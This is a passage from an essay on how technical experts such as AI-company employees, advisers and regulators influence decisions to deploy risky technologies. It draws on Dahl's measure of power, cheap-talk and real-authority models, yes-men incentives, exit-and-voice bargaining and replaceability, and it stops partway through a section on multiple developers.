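# How Technical Experts Influence Technology Deployment Through Institutional Positions

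## Positions, decisions and how influence is measured

The people in companies and governments who decide whether to use a new technology usually know less about it than the researchers and engineers who built or studied it. Sometimes one of those experts concludes that the technology is dangerous. For example, a biologist who advises a health ministry might think that a proposed experiment could start an epidemic, or an employee of an artificial intelligence (AI) company might think that its next model will help people make weapons. The minister or the chief executive still makes the final decision. Does the expert's job, seat or appointment change that decision? Political scientists have tried since at least the 1950s to define influence well enough to answer questions like this, and economists have modelled what happens when a boss depends on a better-informed subordinate. The answer also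 matters to the experts, because the case for working somewhere they distrust often rests on the influence they expect to have there.

A deployment decision is a choice by a company or state to use, release, sell, delay, restrict or withhold a technology. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or block such a decision. A veto is a limited form of formal authority that lets its holder stop a deployment but not order one. Most technical experts have no formal authority. They may still have effective control over a decision that someone else has the right to make, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls real authority.

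### Five positions

Employees of the organisation that makes a technology tend to know the most about it. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about the abilities and risks of their systems, but had weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society (The Washington Times, 2024). They described employees as "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public" (MacRumors, *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers*, 2024).

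An employee can know a great deal and still have little power to block decisions. Employees can object from within (voice) or leave (exit), as William Saunders did when he resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He told the US Senate that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own (Saunders, 2024). Employees can also become whistleblowers, reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

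Challenging an employer can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower statutes would have helped him little, because they protect people who report violations of the law, and the dangers that worried the letter's signatories were not illegal. California has since passed an AI safety law with whistleblower provisions, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). In September 2026 New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish (*New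 York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

Executives and board members have formal authority but lack information, because they see mostly what their staff show them. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over a board, and that top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Directors who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to accept them. A technical expert on a board may therefore have less influence than one would expect from the title. Executives can also lose their posts. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says her objections had nothing to do with the firing, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

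An official adviser counsels a minister, a president or the head of an agency, often as a member of an advisory committee. These committees are panels of outside experts whose recommendations the official may accept or reject. Advisers know their field and see whatever secret or commercial material the official chooses to share, but they cannot block a decision. Most have another job to return to, so they risk losing only the appointment and the access that comes with it. That risk gives them a reason to save their objections for arguments they think they can win.

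A regulator with a veto can block a technology even when a great deal of money is behind it. Regulators know what applicants must submit and can rule only on what the law puts before them. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by the research group AI Impacts, regulators take the blame when something they approve goes badly, get little credit when it goes well, and face no penalty for refusing something good. One of the three cases is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical norms enforced by review boards delayed them. The first covid challenge trial came only after several vaccines had been approved through the usual process.

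An outsider with access holds no post in the organisation, like a professor whom ministers phone or a researcher whom a company allows to test a model before release. Outsiders know the published science and whatever the organisation tells them. They can't block a decision, and they risk mainly their access and some of their reputation. They may matter most while a technology is young. AI Impacts gives the example of geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to offset warming. The editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on researching it, and after two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. It is hard to say whether those papers would have been written anyway.

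### Which decision?

An organisation makes separate decisions about whether to build a technology, release it, delay it or sell it to a particular customer, such as an army, and about what restrictions to attach. Asking whether an expert "stopped" the technology treats these as one decision, but the same person can matter a lot for one and not at all for another. Employees have the most bargaining power while the project still needs their labour. A regulator may hear nothing about the project until someone applies for permission. A sale to one customer can come up years after the general release, when nobody is debating the technology itself.

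Counting only bans misses the influence of regulators who restrict a technology without prohibiting it. Italy banned nuclear power, while the United States continued to allow it, but American safety oversight raised the cost of building plants tenfold, according to AI Impacts. This also slowed the technology's development, because with fewer plants being built, builders took longer to learn how to make them cheaply and safely.

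Observers can also disagree about what counts as winning. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) discusses a case study of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The fund was never created, and the forum got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The case study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Dür replies that a group that achieved its aims should count as highly influential. Observers will likewise disagree about an expert who loses the argument over release but wins a limit on who may use the product, unless they first agree on which decision they are assessing.

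### Counterfactual influence

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what was decided and what would have been decided without the expert's action. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl illustrates the idea with a man on a street corner who silently commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so nobody would say he has power over them. A policeman who turns the same traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on.

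Dahl then puts this in numbers. Let p₁ be the probability of an outcome if a person acts in a certain way, and p₂ the probability of the same outcome if that person does not. The amount of power is

M = p₁ − p₂.

If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once the teacher threatens to fail anyone who hasn't, then M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98. If the probabilities are equal, M is zero, even if everyone appears to obey. M can also be negative. Dahl imagines a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning but goes swimming because his father asked him to mow the lawn. An expert can also have negative influence, such as when a minister goes ahead with a risky project because a respected scientist on the committee makes it look safe.

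Advice can be followed without changing anything. In an invented example, an AI company plans to release a model in March, its safety adviser recommends waiting until June, and the company does. But the computer chips it needs to serve its customers were never going to arrive before June, and management knew it. The chance of a June release was about 0.95 with or without the advice, so the adviser's influence was zero.

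Now suppose that the chips are already in the building and that the advice raises the chance of a delay from 0.1 to 0.6, so M is 0.5. The company will still release in March in four cases out of ten, and the adviser will seem to have failed even though the advice had a large effect on the odds. A single decision is therefore weak evidence of influence. Dahl's measure describes chances over many comparable decisions, but a historian studying one decision knows only how it turned out and has to guess what would have happened without the advice.

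The guess should also allow for replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. If a colleague would have given the same warning a week later, the adviser's own contribution was small, even if the warning mattered.

### Why the record misleads

Famous cases are a biased sample. Discussions of scientists and weapons often cite the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, which people remember for how they ended. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows that choosing cases by their outcome can affect a study's conclusions. She tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases she had picked without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

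For dangerous technologies, the bias can run in either direction. Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that it makes people too pessimistic about restraint. People remember new weapons and failed treaties but overlook weapons that nobody built, even though states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. When a state holds back, later observers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked. A researcher who studies only cases of restraint can just as easily become too optimistic. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology, so it can show that restraint happens and suggest reasons for it, but it can't show how often it happens.

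Even a complete official list can leave out cases of influence. Dür points out that the European Commission's database of proposals omits any initiative that lobbyists stopped before the Commission acted on it. A list of released AI models likewise omits any model that employees persuaded their company not to train.

Anticipation can hide real influence or create the appearance of influence where there is none. Dür's example of hidden influence is EU farm policy, where the Commission probably works out how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform. The lobbies then have little reason to protest, and a researcher who counts their protests will conclude that they are weak. A safety team could have the same hidden influence if everyone expects it to object to a certain kind of product. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describe the reverse. A president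 who sends Congress only bills that a majority will like can see every one pass without having any power over Congress. Similarly, advisers who recommend only what the minister will accept can have every recommendation accepted without influencing the minister.

Finally, agreement can be mistaken for influence. Bachrach and Baratz describe an armed sentry ordering a man in uniform to halt. The man halts because he is a soldier who obeys sentries on principle, and he would have done so even if the sentry had been unarmed. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund discuss the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying are lucky, and that observers mistake their luck for power.

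Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, so the researchers used the votes themselves as a stand-in. Dahl saw that a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it, would top such a ranking without having any influence. Checking who acted first partly solves this. If a corporation's president announces policies and everyone complies, but the head of sales suggested each policy first, the timing suggests that the head of sales may have influenced the president. The two could still have reached the same view independently.

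### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories follow one decision step by step, a method political scientists call process-tracing. A careful historian can weigh rival explanations and press the participants on them, but a few such histories cannot establish how often experts prevail. Objections made in private often leave no record, which historians can mistake for proof that nobody objected. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but participants forget, and Dür notes that lobbyists like to claim impact while officials like to claim independence.

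Comparing records of advice with decisions shows how often the two agree, and it can detect influence that nobody witnessed. It is also the method most likely to overstate the influence of advisers who fit their advice to the decision they expect. If an agency follows its committee's advice nine times in ten, it may be deferring to the committee, or the committee may be telling the agency what it already thinks.

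Experiments come closest to measuring Dahl's M. If a researcher randomly chooses which officials receive a piece of advice, those who receive it and those who don't should differ on average only in the advice, and comparing their decisions gives p₁ − p₂ directly. The result holds for that kind of advice and official, and researchers will not run such experiments on decisions like whether to drop a bomb.

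Surveys and interviews with employees can establish what people saw, what they feared and whether they spoke up, but they mostly capture perceptions of influence. For example, Dür reports that campaign groups and business lobbyists working on European trade policy each complain that the other has all the influence.

Researchers use formal models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, such as when an ill-informed boss does best to follow a subordinate with different aims. These models can explain a pattern or reveal a flaw in a popular argument, but they don't show how often their assumptions hold.

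The record on AI companies and governments is recent and includes many public letters, resignations and announcements. But most internal documents remain secret, and both the companies and their critics have reasons to slant their accounts. The record is therefore better evidence of who objected and what happened next than of what would have happened if no one had objected.

Dür recommends combining methods. He expects process-tracing to understate influence and comparisons of actors' wishes with outcomes to overstate it, so a finding that both support deserves more trust. He offers no rule for cases where the two disagree, and the best option then is probably to ask which of the known biases is large enough to explain the gap.

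## Models of when a decision-maker follows expert advice

Suppose a company is about to release a product, and a manager has to decide how much precaution to take. An expert on the staff knows more about the danger than the manager does, and would take more precaution at any given level of danger, but the manager is free to ignore the expert. Economists have modeled this relationship in several ways and reached different conclusions about when the manager listens, mostly because they assumed different things about what the expert can prove and what the company rewards.

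### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed speaker whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Wolitzky (2024) sets out the simplest case in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. A danger level θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager chooses a level of precaution a, where 0 might mean releasing the product as it is and 1 might mean cancelling it. The manager wants precaution to match the danger and loses (θ − a)² when it doesn't. The expert wants precaution to be higher by b and loses (θ + b − a)². Both know b, but only the expert knows θ.

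Suppose b is 0.1, so an expert who finds a danger of 0.5 wants the precautions suited to a danger of 0.6. If the manager believed every figure, the expert would report 0.6 and get exactly those precautions. If the manager subtracted 0.1 from every report, the expert would report 0.7. Whatever discount the manager applies, the expert has a reason to add more, so the manager can't rely on exact figures.

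Vaguer messages can still work. If the expert can say only "low" or "high", exaggerating means a big jump, which the expert may not want. Let t be the cut point, so that the expert says "low" when the danger is below t and "high" when it is above. A manager who hears "low" knows only that the danger is between 0 and t, and does best to choose the middle of that range, t/2. After "high" the best choice is (1 + t)/2. The expert will stick to this rule only if, at a danger of exactly t, the two messages are equally attractive. At that point the expert wants precaution of t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the manager's two responses:

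t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = 1/4 + t/2,

which gives

t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the cut point is 0.3, and the manager chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An expert who finds a danger of 0.2 wants precaution of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the expert honestly says "low". But an expert who finds a danger of 0.9 can't get more than 0.65. Both the expert and the manager would have been better off with 0.9, which the manager would have chosen if they had known the danger.

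The manager reacts less to a warning from an expert known to lean toward caution, because such an expert will say "high" about fairly modest dangers. Without any advice, the manager would choose 0.5.

| Expert's leaning (b) | Cut point | Precaution after "low" | Precaution after "high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 or more | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

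(The row for b = 0 assumes that the expert has only two messages. An expert with no leaning could just report the exact danger, and the manager would believe it.)

At b = 1/4 the cut point reaches zero, so the expert calls everything "high" and the manager learns nothing. With a smaller bias, an expert known to lean toward worry is more persuasive when they say "low" than an expert with no leaning. If b = 0.1, the manager responds to "low" by cutting precaution by 0.35, compared with 0.25 for an expert with no leaning.

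Smaller disagreements allow more than two messages. Wolitzky's equation for the cut points implies that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.05, three ranges fit, ending at about 0.13, 0.47 and 1. So the expert can describe slight dangers fairly precisely but serious ones only vaguely, whereas one would want a safety adviser to be more precise about the serious ones.

The manager might do better to let the expert decide. With b = 0.1, the manager's average loss is about 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with it. If the expert decided, precaution would be 0.1 higher than the manager wants, and the average loss would be about 0.01. This comparison takes the expert's knowledge as given, but Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision learns about what matters to the expert, while one who has to persuade someone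 else may learn things that are useful to both. They identify problems in which asking for advice is better than delegating for this reason.

Even an expert with a very strong bias can be credible when comparing options. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller who has two goods and gains equally from selling either. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a safety researcher who would like to cancel every release won't persuade anyone by calling a product dangerous, but the manager may believe them about which of two products is more dangerous. This result looks fragile, though, because a researcher who dislikes one of the product teams may rank that team's product as more dangerous for that reason.

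*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with the boss about which project is best but values doing none of them less than the boss does. The adviser leans toward recommending projects that already look good to the boss, sometimes even when a different one would be better for both. A safety adviser who badly wants at least one safeguard adopted could end up recommending the one that management finds easiest to accept.

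Real advisers also seem worse than those in the models at anticipating how listeners will respond. In a laboratory experiment by the economist Alexandra Ballyk, many senders used a strategy that makes sense only if listeners aren't wary. Prompting senders to consider how listeners would respond reduced this mistake. An expert who exaggerates in the hope of being taken seriously may be making the same mistake.

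### Real authority

In the model of Aghion and Tirole, knowledge takes effort, and both the superior and the expert decide how much effort to spend. The superior learns what every option is worth with probability E, and the expert does so with probability e. An informed superior picks their own favourite. An uninformed superior accepts whatever an informed expert proposes, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the expert's interests overlap with their own to some extent. So the expert decides in effect with probability

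(1 − E)e.

For example, suppose a manager has to choose among several plans for releasing a product, most of which would go badly. The cautious expert favours a plan with a long period of testing, and the manager would prefer a quicker one. If E = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the manager knows enough to decide 30% of the time. The expert has no right to decide but gets their way more often than the manager, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. In the remaining 28%, neither knows enough and the company does nothing.

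The expert decides more often when the manager is overloaded. If the manager takes on more projects and E falls to 0.1, the expert's probability of deciding rises to 0.54, even if the expert works no harder. The expert would probably also work harder, because the manager is less likely to overrule what they find. If each extra bit of effort becomes harder in proportion to the effort already made, then e is proportional to 1 − E. In that case, e rises from 0.6 to about 0.77, and the expert's probability of deciding rises to about 0.69.

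Close supervision reduces the expert's influence in two ways. Suppose E, the probability that the manager is informed, rises to 0.65, which halves the chance that the manager is uninformed. The expert's effort also halves, to 0.3, because the expert has less reason to gather information. The probability that the expert decides then falls by three quarters, from 0.42 to 0.105.

Delegation increases the expert's influence more than overload does. If the manager gives up the formal right to decide, nobody can overrule an informed expert, so the probability that the expert's choice prevails is e. This is 0.6 if the expert works no harder than before, but Aghion and Tirole show that delegation makes the expert work harder, which raises e.

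A reputation for excessive caution hurts the expert here, as it does in cheap talk. Managers investigate more when they expect the expert's favourite option to suit them badly, which raises E. The expert may respond by being secretive. An expert could make the manager's investigation easier, perhaps by explaining which tests matter. Aghion and Tirole find that the expert gains from this only if β > e, where β is the value to the expert of the manager's favourite plan, as a fraction of the value of the expert's own favourite. If e = 0.6, an expert who expects the manager's plan to be worth less than 60% as much to them as their own favourite does better to keep quiet.

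How often a decision-maker defers to experts on everyday matters may be a poor guide to what they will do on big decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, superiors tend to delegate the decisions that matter least to them. A superior with many subordinates may also build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, so that the subordinates keep working hard on everything else. So management might accept every recommendation a safety researcher makes about test design for years, then overrule the researcher the first time they disagree about a release with a lot of money at stake.

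The model also assumes that an ignorant superior does nothing. This suits a cautious expert, who often wants nothing done. But at a company that will release the product unless someone objects, the manager compares following the warning with going ahead. Suppose a delay would cost $3 million and prevent a possible accident that would cost $20 million. A manager who cares only about money should delay only if they think the accident is more than 15% likely. An informed expert will sometimes warn of a smaller risk than that, and the manager will go ahead. In that case (1 − E)e is only an upper bound on the expert's real authority, which may be much lower.

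The effect of deadlines probably also depends on what the company does by default. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency increases the expert's real authority, because a hurried manager approves the expert's proposal after a cursory look. But if the company releases a technology by default, urgency leaves the expert less time to find a danger or convince anyone of it.

### Yes-men

An expert's honesty may also depend on how the company judges their work. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studies workers whose supervisors have to evaluate them subjectively because their performance has no objective measure.

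In one model, a boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as how dangerous a product is, and wants an employee to work hard to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the boss can check the employee's report only against the boss's own estimate, and so pays more when the two are close. This encourages effort because an employee who works hard gets nearer to the truth, which on average is also nearer to the boss's estimate. But if the employee can find out the boss's estimate, the same pay scheme also rewards shifting the report toward it.

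Suppose an expert's bonus is $10,000 minus $20,000 times the squared gap between the expert's report and the manager's private estimate. The expert's tests put the danger at 0.8, and the manager thinks it is 0.3. An expert who doesn't know the manager's view does best to report what the tests suggest. But an expert who learns the manager's figure gets $5,000 for an honest report and $10,000 for reporting 0.3. An expert who has only a hint of the manager's view might compromise on 0.55. The manager doesn't know which hints the expert has heard, and so can't infer the test result from the report.

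A manager who takes the agreement at face value will be more confident that the product is fairly safe, although the only test suggested otherwise.

The company could stop tying pay to agreement, but then the worker would lose the incentive to work hard. Prendergast finds that firms may rationally give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest, and that the pull toward conformity probably makes decision-making more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the trade-off isn't inevitable, because a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Companies may not write such contracts, however. Prendergast's survey of the field, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (1999), found considerable evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less evidence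 that firms design contracts the way the theory predicts.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias. In Prendergast's model, a sensible boss would hide their opinion for as long as possible, because revealing it destroys the employee's reason to work. But real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Hanson suggests this is because their own bosses take disagreement from below as a sign that a manager is incompetent. If so, keeping a manager's views secret from the safety staff won't help much, since the manager wants them to know. Rivalry among colleagues may add to the pressure to agree. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013) shows that employees who compete for a prize can make investment decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions.

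Laboratory evidence supports the basic mechanism. In the experiment in *Ingratiation*, one participant divided unequal payments among others after seeing their opinions and how well they had done at a task. In some versions, the others could first change their opinions to match. Those who conformed received more, though the gain was smaller when everyone knew that people could change their opinions strategically. Tying the payer's own earnings to performance made flattery less rewarding but didn't eliminate it. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) found, in theory and in the laboratory, that people conform more when they might be punished and less when they might be rewarded. This suggests that an organisation that punishes false alarms will hear fewer alarms of any kind, while one that rewards people for finding problems may get some dissent.

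### Evidence that can be checked

All of this assumes that the manager can't verify what the expert reports. Economists' models of verifiable disclosure instead assume that people can withhold information but can't lie about it, which leads to a much more hopeful result. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this work to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

An expert who wants as much precaution as possible, however small the danger, conveys nothing in cheap talk, because they would say "high" whatever they found. If the expert instead has test results that the manager can check, the manager learns the truth in every case. Suppose the manager starts by choosing 0.5 when the expert shows nothing. Any expert whose results are above 0.5 will then show them. Silence now means that the danger is below 0.5, so the manager responds to it with 0.25, and experts with results above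 0.25 show theirs too. This continues until silence means no danger at all. A milder expert with b = 0.1 would also reveal everything, so a finding of 0.9 would lead to precaution of 0.9, compared with only 0.65 under cheap talk.

An expert with a known leaning gains a lot from turning an opinion into something the manager can check, such as a test that others can rerun. Such checks also help with yes-men, because the manager can judge the expert's work against something other than the manager's own view.

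The argument requires the manager to know that the evidence exists. If there is a 50% chance that the expert has no results, the manager cannot tell whether a silent expert is hiding something. The same extreme expert will then hide every result below about 0.41, and the manager will respond to silence with precaution of about 0.41. A product team that wants to release can hide alarming results in the same way. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance which tests it will run, so that a missing result looks suspicious.

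Whether a decision-maker follows expert advice also depends on who has to produce the evidence. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add to their model a project that would cause the superior a loss. If the expert's information is verifiable, even an uninformed superior can refuse to approve any project until the expert has shown that it isn't the harmful one. A manager could likewise require a product team to show that its product is safe. If the manager instead requires the safety expert to show that the product is dangerous, doubts that the expert can't document won't affect the decision. The dangers of a new technology are often hard to document, because the accident hasn't happened yet and the best evidence is someone's judgement. Engineers' unheeded warnings before accidents are an obvious place to look for this problem.

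A result is verifiable only to someone who can understand it. If the manager needs the expert to explain what it means, the explanation is itself cheap talk. A second expert might help, but only if the manager has some reason to think the two don't share a bias.

### What the models leave out

In the cheap-talk model, the manager knows exactly how much more cautious the expert is. Real managers have to guess, and a manager who wants to release has a motive to guess high and may then see every warning as proof of bias. The model also assumes that the manager and the expert start with the same beliefs about how likely each level of danger is. In many real disputes about technology, people disagree about these likelihoods, and would even if they wanted the same things.

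The basic versions of these models also cover only a single decision. An expert who advises the same manager for years has a reputation to protect, which could encourage honesty or discourage it. For example, a manager may take an expert less seriously after they report a surprising danger, even if they were right to report it. Most people also dislike lying, which the standard models of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure leave out. Field experiments on officials can show whether advice changes decisions, but not which model explains the change.

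The experts in these models can't go to the press, organise their colleagues or resign, and the company has no competitor about to release a similar product. The models also include only the manager's and the expert's gains and losses. If an accident would mostly hurt other people, a manager can respond rationally to excellent advice and still release a product that harms the public. Each model has only one expert, so none accounts for the possibility that the expert could be replaced.

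## Models of joining, staying, leaving and refusing

An expert whose advice has no effect can still quit, or refuse the job to begin with. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or complain, and that each option affects the other. A complaint is more effective when the person making it might leave. But people who leave stop complaining, and those who care most tend to go first. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad even after it began losing business to trucks, because the customers who would have pushed hardest for improvements had already switched.

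### When a threat to leave works

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as a costly step that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Voice, meaning a say in the organisation's policy, is also costly, but it gives members a share of what they and the organisation save when nobody leaves.

Suppose a researcher wants three months of safety testing before a release, and the company plans none. Each month of testing is worth $100,000 to the researcher, so a release without testing is as bad for them as losing $300,000. Quitting would cost them only $200,000, so the threat to quit is credible. Losing the researcher would cost the company $2 million, and each month of delay costs it $500,000. One month of testing is just enough to make the researcher stay, so a company that sets policy alone will offer one month, which saves it $1.5 million compared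 with losing the researcher. A researcher who has a say in the policy and can claim half of that saving gets another month and a half of testing.

The threat to quit fails if quitting would cost the researcher $400,000, perhaps in forfeited shares. The researcher will then stay even with no testing, so the company has no reason to offer any. Pay that employees lose by leaving therefore protects a company from their objections. The threat also fails if the company can replace the researcher for $300,000, because that is cheaper than a month's delay. Nobody has measured what an AI company loses when a safety researcher leaves. Recruiting costs would be easy enough to estimate, but bad press and the effect on colleagues probably matter more.

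Early departures can leave the remaining staff with no bargaining power. Suppose five colleagues object to a release as much as they would to losing $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000 respectively, and quitting would cost each of them $350,000. The two who object most will quit and the other three won't, so the company faces no further threat of resignations over the release. The two might have achieved more by threatening to leave than by leaving. But threats stop being believable if nobody ever carries them out, and a departure can alert people outside the company.

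People with fewer alternatives have more reason to complain, but their threats to leave are weaker. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) models this for customers and concludes that complaints are more likely in concentrated markets, which it tests on tweets to US airlines. This is only weak evidence about employees, who have much more to lose than airline customers. But a researcher who thinks every leading AI company is dangerous is in a similar position to a customer with few alternatives, since moving to a competitor wouldn't solve the problem.

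### Replaceability

The effect of refusing a job depends on what the employer does next. Suppose 1,000 people work on a technology and one of them withdraws. Employers have to raise pay slightly to attract someone else, which draws in new workers but also leads employers to cut some posts. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this textbook model to examine how many jobs are created when one person enters a field. The same reasoning applies in reverse when someone withdraws.

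The answer depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. If D is 0.5 and S is 1, a 1% rise in pay removes 5 posts and attracts 10 workers, which would close a gap of 15. One withdrawal leaves a gap of only 1, so pay rises by a fifteenth of 1%. On average, a third of a post disappears and new workers fill the other two thirds. In general,

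work lost = D / (D + S).

The formula's result, a third of a post, is an average across withdrawals. Most withdrawals change nothing, but a few lead an employer to hire one person fewer.

80,000 Hours estimates that taking a job adds almost no posts where regulations fix their number, as with trainee barristers in Britain. It probably adds less than half a post in banking and consulting, because workers there move easily to other industries, and between half a post and a whole one in charities, whose staff strongly prefer that kind of work. The model does not hold for very specialised jobs, because the employer hires anyone good enough, and taking such a job may add nearly a whole post.

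Nobody seems to have estimated these elasticities for AI researchers, and there are few estimates even for ordinary occupations. One study estimated an elasticity of supply of 1.4 for teachers at individual Norwegian schools. AI companies pay a small number of people very high salaries, which suggests that those people are hard to replace. But safety jobs at these companies attract far more applicants than there are posts, and if the number of posts is fixed, one refusal does not reduce the amount of work done.

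The effect of refusing also depends on whether someone refuses to work for one company or for the whole industry. In a perfectly competitive market, a single company can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage, so S is effectively infinite and the company can replace anyone who refuses without raising pay. A researcher who boycotts one AI company and joins a competitor could therefore have no effect on either company's size, while one who leaves the field reduces the industry's total size.

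The formula counts posts but doesn't account for how well people do the work. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for oversimplifying the argument, including when using it as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Employers often can't find anyone else suitable, and the person they choose is usually better at the job than the runner-up. Even if half the harm done by someone in a very harmful job would have happened anyway, that person still adds a lot of harm.

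The person who takes a job in an expert's place leaves or turns down another one, which someone else then fills, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect". An expert who turns down a job at a weapons laboratory might draw a colleague away from vaccine research. Experts who compare themselves only with their immediate replacement overlook these further effects.

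Replaceability also affects bargaining power. If someone just as good would take the job, an expert does little harm by accepting it, but the company also loses little by letting the expert go. So an expert who joins a dangerous company because "somebody else would do it anyway" shouldn't expect much influence from threatening to quit. They might still have influence because of what they know or because they are more willing than the replacement to speak up.

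### Taking the job because someone else would

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues that people who want to do good should often take a lucrative but morally controversial job and donate much of their pay. His example is Sophie, who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she refuses, someone else takes the job and the company probably emits at least as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, she can donate money that her replacement would have kept. MacAskill concludes that the people most harmed by climate change would ask her to take the job if they were well informed. The argument for joining a dangerous project to influence it has the same structure, with influence in place of donations.

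MacAskill assumes that someone else would fill Sophie's post if she declined it. In the labour-market model, this assumption is exactly right only if the number of posts is fixed or the supply of workers responds without limit to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5 for demand and 1 for supply, accepting the job adds a third of an engineer's work to the industry, and her donations have to outweigh the harm done by that extra work.

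MacAskill argues that working for an immoral organisation can be admirable, citing Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories inefficiently. Few experts who join an AI company plan to do the job badly, and the company probably chose them because it expected them to do it better than the next candidate. So an expert hired to make the product more capable is likely to add more to the danger than a replacement would, unless they use the position to reduce it.

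A post on a blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises the possibility that the harm is too large to offset. It quotes Allen, who claims to have spent more than three decades on Wall Street, as saying that people in mortgage securitisation would have to give charity "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they caused. This is a good objection to the industry as a whole, but an individual's decision depends on how much harm they add, which could be much less than an equal share of the industry's total.

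Some objections don't depend on consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them. If he refuses, a more zealous person will take the job and advance the weapons further. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill grants this about George but replies that many people choosing a career have no such commitment, or have one based on a mistaken belief about what refusing would achieve. Experts who already believe a technology is dangerous seem more like George than like the people MacAskill describes.

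MacAskill also considers the risks that people will burn out, fail to get the job or gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that donors announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed to give. A deed can't bind an expert to keep objecting, but the expert could announce in advance which decisions would make them resign. This would guard against changing values and make the threat to leave more credible.

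### Several developers

An expert who completely stops one company may still not stop the technology. Suppose that five companies could each release a dangerous product, that each does so with probability 0.1, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

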